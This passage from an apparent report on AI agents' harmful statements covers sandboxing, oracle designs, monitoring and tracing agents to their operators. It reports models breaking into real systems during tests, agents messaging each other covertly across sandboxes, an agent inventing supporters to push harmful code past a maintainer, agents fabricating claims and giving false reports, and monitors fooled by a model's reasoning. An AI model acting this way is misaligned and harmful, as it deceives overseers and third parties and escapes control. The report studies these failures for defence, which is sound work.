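The two results are easier to compare as percentiles. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a leftover effect of 0.75 standard deviations means that the average person who saw the claim and its correction believes the claim more strongly than about 77 percent of people who never saw it. The correlation of 0.05 corresponds to about 54 percent, where 50 percent would mean no leftover effect. The two analyses drew on different sets of experiments, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither focused on accusations against private individuals, so neither number should be applied directly to someone like Shambaugh.

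Corrections work on real misinformation as well as on stories invented for laboratory studies. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the misinformation had raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points. These results are encouraging, though the researchers showed the fact-checks directly to participants.

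The most worrying evidence about reputations comes from *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016). In three experiments, people read a damaging false claim about a politician and then a correction. The correction changed their factual beliefs, but they still thought less of the politician than people who had never seen the claim, even when the correction came immediately. Similarly, a customer might accept that a caterer never poisoned anyone and still feel slightly uneasy about ordering from them.

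Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well after a delay, after the claim had been repeated several times, or when the claim had come from a credible source. An agent's operator should therefore retract a false statement quickly and from the same account. The fake health department notice would also be harder to correct than the anonymous post, as well as doing more damage in the first place.

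### Is there a backup for a reputation?

When a shop restores its database from a backup, every later query gets the right answer, and nobody has to be persuaded of anything. A correction has to reach each reader and then change that reader's mind. If it reaches a share r of the readers and removes a share e of the effect on each of them, the damage that remains is

original damage × (1 − r × e)

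Suppose the caterer's correction reaches 60 percent of the customers who saw the fake health department notice and removes three quarters of the notice's effect on those it reaches. The expected loss falls from 6,000 dollars to 3,300. Even if the correction reaches every customer, 1,500 dollars of the loss remains. The remaining loss may be larger in practice, because some customers will have signed with another caterer before they see the correction.

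For a reputation, the closest equivalent to a backup is probably an independent record that readers can check, along with people who already know the victim well. Shambaugh had the public discussion of the rejected code and a history of contributions under his own name. But such a record helps only with readers who look at it, whereas a restored database serves everyone. Somebody with little presence online has a much thinner record, and their first prominent search result could be the accusation.

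Holding a statement for review before release avoids having to change readers' minds later. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of false accusations, the caterer's expected loss drops from 6,000 dollars to 1,200, which is less than the expected loss with a correction that reaches everybody. Combining the two would reduce it to 300 dollars if the accusations the reviewer misses are no harder to correct than the others. They may well be harder, since a plausible accusation is more likely to get past a reviewer.

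Reviewing a draft blog post also takes more knowledge than approving a deletion. A list of pending changes shows which table will be deleted, but a reviewer can't tell from the draft alone whether its claims about a stranger are true. A cruder rule could still help, such as holding any post that criticises a named private person until the operator has read it. MJ Rathbun's operator had set up the agent to publish without this check, and read the blog afterwards to find out what it had been doing. Human review of every output is impractical for a search engine that writes summaries on demand.

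Retraction mostly protects people who haven't read the statement yet. The Munich order can likewise stop Google from repeating the claims about the publishers, but it doesn't correct them for people who have already seen them.

Sending a correction to everyone who read a statement would do more, but someone has to know who they were. This is easiest with email. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* had a list of the contacts it wrote to, so its owner could send each of them a correction, though it might not reach people they had forwarded the warning to. A chatbot company could sometimes do the same if it kept records of which accounts received a false claim, but it would have to store who had asked about whom, which has obvious privacy risks. The publisher of an ordinary blog post usually has no list of its readers.

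Notifying recipients of a correction can also backfire, because it will remind some of them of an accusation they had skimmed or forgotten. If only five of the caterer's customers had opened the post, writing to all 40 would tell the other 35 about a rumour of food poisoning. Thorson's results suggest that some of those 35 would think a little less of the caterer even if they fully believed the correction.

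## Whether sandboxing prevents harm from statements

Corrections usually leave some of the damage behind, so it would be better to contain a harmful statement before anyone reads it. Operators already try to contain harmful actions by running agents in sandboxes. The argument for relying on a sandbox is short:

1. A sandbox blocks every change that the agent could make outside it.
2. An agent can do harm only by changing something outside.
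3. So an agent in a sandbox is harmless.

Whether a sandbox blocks every outside change depends on how it is built. Even if it blocks them all, the claim that harm requires such a change is wrong whenever somebody reads the sandbox's output, because the output can cause harm through what the reader takes it to mean.

### Test environments left online by mistake

Before AI companies release new models, they test how well those models can attack computer systems. In a common exercise, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The practice machines should have no connection to the internet.

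In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such an environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models hadn't needed to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports. Neither company knew until the review, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the access either.

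Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't the rate at which sandboxes leak, because it excludes any run in which the connection was open but the model never used it to break into anything.

Every prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed this. In September, Anthropic revised that view and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the incident that worried the company most, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved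 much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The break-ins were execution harm, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. But the company's investigators also read the model's written reasoning, which contributed to a public account that was too generous. Isolating the test machines doesn't prevent that kind of harm, because the investigators would still read what the model wrote about itself.

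Messages can also travel between sandboxes. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found they could leave notes for one another in a software service their test sessions shared. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

By contrast, there was no misconfiguration to fix in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, because the institute gave the agent internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. According to Lu and Bengio, the agent tried to get harmful code into a real public software project. It invented several people who appeared to support the change, sent misleading messages to the project's human maintainer, and kept pressing even after someone had identified the code as harmful. The plan depended on a person believing what the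 agent wrote.

### Why a perfect sandbox is not enough

Even a sandbox with no leaks can fail to prevent harm from what an agent says. In the household budget example, the agent works on a copy of the spreadsheet, overlooks a tax bill and tells the owner that she has 3,000 dollars to spare. She books a holiday and then can't pay the tax. The harm happened because she believed the agent's report, even though the agent changed nothing outside the sandbox.

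In the notation H(a, b), the sandbox holds the action at its baseline, a₀, but readers' beliefs can still move from b₀ to b₁. This removes execution harm and leaves interpretive harm unchanged. It also removes any harm that requires both a bad action and a false belief, such as most of the harm at the clinic with the allergy records.

A defender of the argument could reply that the reader is outside the sandbox, so a change in her beliefs is an outside change. This reply supports the claim that harm requires an outside change, but it also means the sandbox doesn't block every outside change, since it lets the report through. The argument works only if "change" includes beliefs in one premise and excludes them in the other.

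The sandbox could also block the report, but then she would learn nothing about her budget. Even a sandbox built only for testing has to let some information out. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes capturing evidence in its definition of an AI sandbox, and that evidence is for people to read.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that perfect confinement would not make an oracle safe. An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions, but a skilled enough one could use those answers to trick people into giving it more control. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release earns it the highest possible reward. A design that is safe under those assumptions should be safe for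 weaker systems too.

They admit that nobody knows how easily an oracle could manipulate people. The evidence they mention is thin, consisting of informal role-playing games in which one person plays the oracle and tries to talk another into letting it out, with a surprisingly high success rate.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle can do harm without saying anything false. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system for predicting stock prices that forecasts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust the system enough, the prediction itself could bankrupt the company. The forecast would then be accurate, and the system would earn full reward.

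The system can improve its score by moving the market if its designers score it on prices that traders set after seeing its forecast. If they train it on old prices instead, its forecasts can't affect the results, so training doesn't favor forecasts that move the market.

Sometimes any of several forecasts would be accurate once announced, because people act on them. Suppose a small bank's customers trust an oracle. If the oracle puts the bank's chance of failing this year at 2 percent, they leave their money where it is and the chance is 2 percent. If it says 90 percent, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance is 90 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, so rewarding accuracy gives the oracle no reason to choose the one that makes the bank less likely to fail.

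### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy is the counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a program can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle answers, and then a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people do see it, but the system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero.
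4. Occasionally the system erases the answer unread. A program waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the true result and o is the oracle's answer. I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the expected value gets the best average score. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

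Say a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 million or 8 million dollars if nobody sees a forecast. An answer of 6 million is off by 2 million either way, so the average squared error is 4. An answer of 8 million is either exactly right or off by 4 million, so the average squared error is 8. The oracle does best by answering 6 million.

The oracle gains nothing by designing an answer to manipulate people. Its reward is zero if people read the answer, whatever they do next. If the system erases the answer, nobody can be manipulated, and the oracle has probably lost accuracy for no benefit. This holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the program that scores it.

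Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 (4.2 + 3.6) after a forecast of 6. The network's error shrank to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the published ones.

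A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle instead gives 6, which would be correct if nobody saw the forecast. This design removes the oracle's incentive to mislead an investor, but she could easily take 6 as the profit the company will actually report, and she would be wrong by 1.8.

The oracle also learns slowly, since it gets feedback only on erased answers. If the system erases one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Each erasure leaves someone without an answer. They can't simply ask a second oracle, because the first one might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

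The biggest restriction is that a program must be able to score the answer without human help. Jason Lemkin's question whether his data was recoverable would qualify, because a program could try the rollback on a copy. No such test exists for whether Scott Shambaugh is a prejudiced gatekeeper.

### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick its answer from a list of acceptable answers that people draw up in advance. Each bit of information doubles the number of possible answers, so an answer picked from a list of eight carries three bits (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The oracle can't give a threat or a bribe as its answer unless somebody put it on the list.

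For example, an investor could ask the oracle which of eight companies' shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's final rank. The oracle earns 1 for naming the company that comes first, about 0.71 for the third, and 0 for the last.

People always read this oracle's answers, so it can still earn reward by making self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose it is asked which of two companies' shares will rise more. Without a forecast, company A's would rise 4 percent and company B's 2 percent, but being named by the oracle adds 3 points. If the oracle names A, A rises 7 percent and B rises 2, but if it names B, B rises 5 percent and A rises 4. The oracle earns full reward either way, so in effect it decides which company's shares rise more. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend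 asking only questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

A five-bit limit makes an oracle much less useful, because it can give only 32 different answers, barely enough to pick out a letter of the alphabet, and can't explain its choice. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. Splitting it between two oracles, with five bits each, is risky if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, because the two halves could combine into a dangerous message that neither oracle could send alone. A single oracle could do the same over a series of questions, so its reward must depend only on its next answer.

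### Scientist AI

Both of these designs are meant to contain a system that may already have goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a system without such goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing any outcome. It would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones.

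They accept that even this system would affect the world through the people who use its answers. One of their remedies borrows from the counterfactual oracle. Users would ask the system what would happen if its answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. A second copy would then judge whether showing people the answer could do harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. The core of the system, called the Predictor, learns from a fixed set of data, and its training must not reward it for the effects of its answers. It can predict that a forecast will bankrupt a company, but its training does not reward it if that happens.

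The Predictor's training data also separates facts from claims. As Lu and Bengio explain, if a company says that its product is safe, the data records that the company said so and leaves open whether the product is safe. That would make the Predictor less likely to treat a claim as fact than the AI Village agents that accepted a colleague's account of an endorsement. The formal paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished method.

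A separate layer of software checks each answer before releasing it. The designers choose a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if the system withholds the answer. If releasing the answer raises the event's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it, the system gives no answer.

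Suppose the harmful event is the small bank failing, and the chance of this is 1 percent if the system says nothing and 3 percent if it publishes its forecast. Publishing raises the log-odds by about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.7, which allows the odds to roughly double, would block the forecast.

The formal version also deals with self-fulfilling predictions more directly. It looks for an answer that will still be correct after people have seen it, so for the fictional company it would give 10.5, not 6. If several answers qualify, as with the bank, the software has to choose among them by explicit rules, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The choice still affects what happens to the bank, but people can inspect the rules used to make it.

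### Removing a motive does not remove mistakes

The safety argument in the 2026 paper is about Predictors that do harm through many coordinated errors. Its main result is that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice.

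They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take so many errors at once. In one example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take a wrong judgment at 100 critical moments for each of them. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. The calculation is only an illustration, since real errors aren't independent.

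A single false statement about a person can harm them. If a system gives 10,000 answers about different people and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 100 will be wrong, and any one of those could lead to someone losing a job. The coordination argument doesn't cover these errors, because the paper's guarantee excludes honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, along with deliberate misuse by people.

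The false statements in this report's main cases don't seem to have needed a motive, so an oracle with no motive to manipulate anyone could have made them too. Replit's chief executive blamed missing documentation for the agent's wrong answer about the rollback, and nothing in Jake Moffatt's case suggests that Air Canada's chatbot stood to gain from misleading him.

Scientist AI might still reduce such errors because it gives probabilities and should express doubt when its evidence is weak. If the agent had told Lemkin that the rollback had a 40 percent chance of working, he would have had good reason to try it. But the design can't control how people interpret a number, and he could also have taken 40 percent to mean that the rollback wouldn't work.

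The release check is designed as if saying nothing were always safe, which is wrong if the answer would have warned a patient about a dangerous combination of medicines. Many answers that each pass the check could also have a large combined effect. If the designers listed damage to a business's reputation as a harmful event, the check could block a true report of food poisoning as readily as a false one.

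### A sandbox for statements

A sandbox for statements would have to hold an agent's words where they can't mislead anyone until a person decides to release them. The obvious version is a queue of drafts awaiting approval.

A draft queue is a reasonable safeguard for blog posts and emails to strangers, but it lacks one of the main advantages of an ordinary sandbox. In a sandbox, an operator can let an agent delete a table from a copy of the database and see what breaks. There is no equivalent test for an accusation, so the reviewer has to guess how readers will react.

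A draft can also mislead the person reviewing it. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. In the UK test, the maintainer's review worked much like a draft queue for code, and the agent put its effort into persuading the maintainer.

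A review queue doesn't help when the reviewer is the person who needs protection. Lemkin was the only person reading the agent's replies to him. Unless someone at Replit had checked them first, he would have had to approve a statement that he had no way of knowing was false.

A company can also show a statement to a small audience before releasing it widely. Suppose its agent writes an email to 10,000 customers that will mislead one in every 200 of them into an expensive mistake. Sending it to everyone would harm about 50 people. A trial with 100 customers would harm only 0.5 people on average, but there is a 61 percent chance that it would harm nobody and the company would then send the email to everyone. Even if someone in the trial is misled, the company may not hear about it for weeks.

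A small audience also doesn't protect the person who asked. The chatbot gave its statement about bereavement fares only to Moffatt, who lost money because of it.

A list of approved answers, like the one the low-bandwidth oracle uses, would probably have worked better for the customer. Air Canada could have written eight statements about bereavement fares and let the chatbot choose among them. None would have said that he could apply after travelling, because the airline's policy ruled that out. The chatbot might still have picked an irrelevant statement, and customers with unusual questions would have had to phone, but it couldn't have invented a policy.

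Limiting an agent to a list of approved statements works for refund policies because the airline can make sure that every statement on the list is true for every customer. But "These are safe to take together" is true of some pairs of medicines and false of others, so a pharmacy can't make the sentence safe by approving its wording in advance.

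## Whether monitoring catches harm from statements

Most agents can't work from a list of approved statements, so their operators need some way to check what the agents write. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. An operator can often tell from its own records that an action was unauthorised, but is much less likely to be able to tell from them that a statement will hurt someone.

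### What a monitor has to know

An events company might have an agent that looks after a database and writes to clients. If the agent proposes to delete an old table of orders and to email 40 clients that a caterer has failed a hygiene inspection, a monitor has to decide whether to allow each action.

| What the monitor needs | Deleting the table | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|
| The grant | Lists the tables the agent may delete | Allows emails to clients, whatever they say |
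| The source of the instruction | The owner, or a note planted in a file | The owner, or a note planted in a file |
| The truth of the claim | Not needed | Whether this caterer really failed |
| The audience | Not needed | 40 clients, and anyone they forward it to |
| The apparent author | Not needed | The events company, or the inspector it mentions |
| What readers will do | Not needed | Perhaps cancel their bookings |

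The company can look up everything in the deletion column. In the email column, the grant and the source of the instruction are the same whether or not the caterer failed. The email is a useful warning if the caterer did fail, and someone could get ill if it were blocked, but it could ruin the caterer's business if the claim is false.

Judging a deletion can also be hard. An agent may have permission to delete a table even when deleting it is a bad idea, and it can be wrong about which database it is connected to. But the facts needed to judge the deletion are about the company's own systems, so a careful operator can usually get them.

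When an agent reports on its own work, a monitor can compare the report with the logs, as Kaya and colleagues did with their shop databases. This is nearly as easy as checking a deletion. Claims about other people are harder to check because the monitor usually can't access the evidence.

### What a monitor found in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. A small model first discarded conversations that were unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion:

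- Reality distortion, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion, where the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their own values.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces them that the forest is degraded scrubland, that distorts their view of reality. They could also know the facts but give in to pressure to put the economy ahead of the environment, which distorts their value judgment. Or they could keep their own view but submit a public comment, drafted by the chatbot, that doesn't express it.

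Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076 percent, or about 1,140 conversations in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

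The chatbot rarely invented facts in these conversations. More often it agreed too readily with what the user believed, most commonly about what another person thought or felt. For example, a user might describe a partner's behaviour and be told that he is "clearly a narcissist", a claim that no monitor can check by looking it up.

The rating model was instructed to rely on its judgment of expert consensus instead of researching every claim. One example of a severe case in its instructions is a chatbot that treats a user's fear that her husband is poisoning her as very serious and tells her to leave immediately, without any verification. If he were poisoning her, leaving would be the right decision. So in cases like this, the rating measures how readily the chatbot confirmed a claim without evidence, which is visible in the transcript, rather than whether the claim was false.

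That is a reasonable substitute for the truth, but false statements that sound sober are more likely to pass. Air Canada's chatbot calmly gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer about fares, without flattering him or confirming a conspiracy. A monitor without the airline's policy would probably have passed it.

The ratings were also imprecise. In a test on 50 conversations, the larger model's rating matched a human's exactly 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. In a separate test, the small model wrongly discarded about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion.

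### Users who treat the AI as an authority

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI's judgment as superior to their own. Severe cases were rare. Users most often gave the AI the role of an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission to eat or sleep.

The study doesn't count authority projection as harmful in itself, because deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible. But conversations with more of it were more likely to have moderate or severe distortion and, among conversations with that level of distortion, more likely to contain signs of actual harm. These are only correlations, and people already in trouble may be more inclined to defer.

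A monitor can sometimes observe how much authority a reader gives an AI system, because users write things like "you know better than me". A monitor that checks outgoing emails lacks this evidence. A client who reads an email about a caterer may trust it completely, but the draft can't show that.

A long conversation can also give a monitor time to step in. In most of the groups of conversations with reality distortion, the distortion got worse as the conversation went on. By contrast, an agent can delete a database in one command, which may leave a monitor no time to stop it.

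### Why the study measures potential harm

A transcript usually ends before the user acts. It also doesn't show the user's values, so a reader can't tell whether a decision went against them. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for harm. They compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, who depends on the doctor for both treatment and information. This dependence creates a potential for harm even if the doctor uses the influence well.

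The researchers also searched for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. They found no cases of actual value judgment distortion.

These figures are probably too low, because someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's advice has little reason to come back and report how it went. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow users across conversations. Doing so would reveal more about what users do, but it would require watching them much more closely, and many would reasonably object.

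### User ratings as an alarm

Companies could try to find harmful conversations by asking users for a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues tested this on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

In the results for actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave better ratings than average, while those whose actions had been distorted gave much worse ones. Unlike people who regret sending a message, people who believe something false usually don't know that anything went wrong. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so some users may have liked a different part, and people who leave ratings aren't typical users. Even so, a company that reviewed only its worst-rated conversations would miss many of the users it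 had misled.

User feedback can miss harm from a chatbot's statements because the person harmed may not be in the conversation. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him because a chatbot called him a narcissist can't rate that response. Complaints are a better way to detect wrongly deleted records, since the owner will probably notice the loss and has good reason to report it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

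Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the harm it looks for is rare. Take a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- It correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations.
- It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 others.
- It raises 10,940 flags in total, and about 9 percent of them are right.

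Catching more of the harmful conversations barely raises the share of flags that are right. If the monitor caught all 1,000, only about 9 percent of its flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 ordinary conversations, instead of one in 100.

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that looks for unauthorised deletions, but those flags are easier to resolve because a program can compare each deletion with the permissions the agent was granted. If that cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and none of the real cases, about 100 false alarms would remain and 90 percent of the remaining flags would be right. For statements, a person often has to do the second check, such as finding out whether a caterer failed an inspection. At ten minutes per flag, 10,940 flags would take more than 1,800 hours.

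A company could instead monitor only the subjects where harm is most common. At the rate reported in *Who's in Charge?*, about 80 out of 1,000 conversations about relationships and lifestyle would have moderate or severe potential for distortion. The same monitor would correctly flag 76 of them and wrongly flag about 9 others, so 89 percent of its flags would be right. But many of the 80 would be moderate cases, and the monitor would not check conversations about other subjects, such as air fares.

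How much the false alarms matter also depends on what a flag does. If it only makes the chatbot check its answer again, 9,990 false alarms in a million conversations matter little, but they matter more if each one suspends a user's account.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can search this text for a plan to deceive someone. This search can't catch a false statement if the model has no such plan or doesn't write the plan down.

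Agents in AI Village sent charities emails full of false claims. Tekofsky reports that the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing a case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up player numbers for a puzzle game, its reasoning contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That reads like an ordinary marketing plan, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for deception would have missed the fabrication.

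OpenAI's o3 had a habit of inventing placeholders for information it lacked, such as the name of a social media account, which would be even harder to catch this way. The agents' memories are compressed over time, and Tekofsky thinks o3's memory then no longer showed which details it had made up. When o3 later passed one of them on as fact, its latest reasoning might contain nothing suspicious. A monitor would need to have kept the reasoning in which o3 invented the detail and linked it to the later claim.

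Comparing a statement with the evidence the agent had may be more useful than looking for bad intentions. Claude Opus 4.1's memory file contained the charity's refusal, so a monitor with access to it could have flagged "validated and deploying globally" as wrong without deciding whether the agent was lying. This only works if the agent has evidence against its own claim, so it would miss a false statement about the airline's refund policy from an agent that had never seen the policy.

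A monitor depends less on reading an agent's reasoning to catch harmful actions than to catch harmful statements, because it can also see the agent's commands. An agent that deletes a database without explaining why still sends a delete command. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

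### Tracing an agent to its operator

When monitoring fails, the victim may want to know whose agent it was. Scott Shambaugh had to wait for the agent's anonymous operator to come forward. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, Hugging Face could see the attack when OpenAI's models broke in, but had no standard way to tell that OpenAI was behind it.

That paper proposes a way to connect an agent to an account. Most capable agents send their text to a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic hosts, and the hosting company keeps logs of what each account sent. The tracing works as follows:

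1. A trusted authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. It could be an invented reference code in a reply to the agent's email.
2. The authority notes when the agent read it.
3. It asks each hosting company to search its logs from around that time for the signal.
4. If the signal turns up, the company can see which account the agent belongs to.

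A code is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the paper's tests, exact-match searches found every code placed in a conversation or a server's response, although some software that summarises web pages removed codes before they reached the model.

An operator who wants to avoid detection can have another program reword everything the agent reads, which destroys the code. The authority can instead use features of the content, such as a caller's mood or way of speaking. A single feature, such as anger, is too common to identify anyone, so the authority secretly picks several at random from a longer list, and the company looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

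The table gives results with five hidden features. The company had to find at least three of them in conversations and at least four in the other tests. In the last column, the operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared.

| Test | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
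| Conversations | 96% | 1.5% | 83% | 19% |
| Web pages | 97% | 10.6% | 96% | 94% |
| Hacking exercises | 96% | 3.6% | 93% | 71% |

Targeted rewriting was very effective in conversations, where each feature appears in few places. Using nine features improved detection a great deal, and the company still found about 85 percent of the marked conversations after rewriting. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would seriously hinder an agent running a scam. The conversations were synthetic, so the method may do better or worse on real ones.

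As with a monitor's flags, even a small error rate produces many false matches when many conversations are checked. If 2,000 unrelated conversations were active at the time, a 1.5 percent error rate would produce about 30 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, with nine features and at least six matches, would reduce this to about four, but it found only 79 percent of the marked conversations. The method therefore gives investigators a list of candidates, and suspending an account on this evidence alone would be a mistake.

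Tracing also requires the hosting company to cooperate, and can't reach an operator who runs a model on their own computers. The agent must still be reading new material after the victim notices the harm, or it won't receive the code.

Within those limits, tracing works for harmful actions as well as statements, because it depends on what the agent reads, not what it does. It could identify the owner of a price-monitoring agent that overloads a website as easily as the owner of an agent that harasses people. Stopping the price-monitoring agent ends most of the harm, but stopping an agent like MJ Rathbun only prevents further posts.

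### Labels and provenance marks

A label tells the reader that an AI wrote a text. A provenance mark is a signal in or attached to the text that software can use to identify the text's source. One common type is a watermark, which is made by biasing a model towards certain words as it writes. A detector checks whether those words are unusually frequent. Rewording the text can remove the watermark. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that a watermark can at best identify the model, which thousands of accounts may share.

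Labels can correct mistakes about who wrote a message, but they have much less effect on whether people believe it. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 percent of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, and 31 percent thought an AI had. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed the label, but the messages changed their policy views almost exactly as much as they changed the views of people who saw no label.

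A stronger warning may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. A banner shown to some participants throughout the chat, saying that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these also read that such agreement can damage relationships.

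The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. They had no reliable effect on how strongly people believed they were in the right, or on whether they intended to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a slight benefit, but Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such warnings could create a false sense of protection. A company could measure the fall in trust and conclude that its warning had worked.

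More detailed disclosures can change what readers do. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested disclosures on news articles and found that a one-line disclosure left trust about the same as no disclosure. A detailed account of how the newsroom had used AI lowered trust, but readers also checked the sources more often. Checking is useful because it can show readers whether a claim is true.

Unfortunately, detailed disclosures also led to fewer subscriptions in the same experiment. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Dishonest operators can leave the label off, and even honest operators therefore have a reason to say as little as possible.

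Missing labels can also mislead. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning. The effect persists when people know how the labelling works. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), on how social media platforms label AI content, cites some studies in which labels helped counter misinformation and others in which they reduced belief in true claims. Both side effects are to be expected if readers treat "AI-generated" as a rough sign that something is false.

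Labeling the attack on Shambaugh as AI-written would probably have added little. The dispute was openly about AI-generated code, so most readers must have known or suspected that an AI agent had written the post, and some of them still took its side. The name of a responsible operator would have been more useful, because Shambaugh could then have asked the operator for a retraction.

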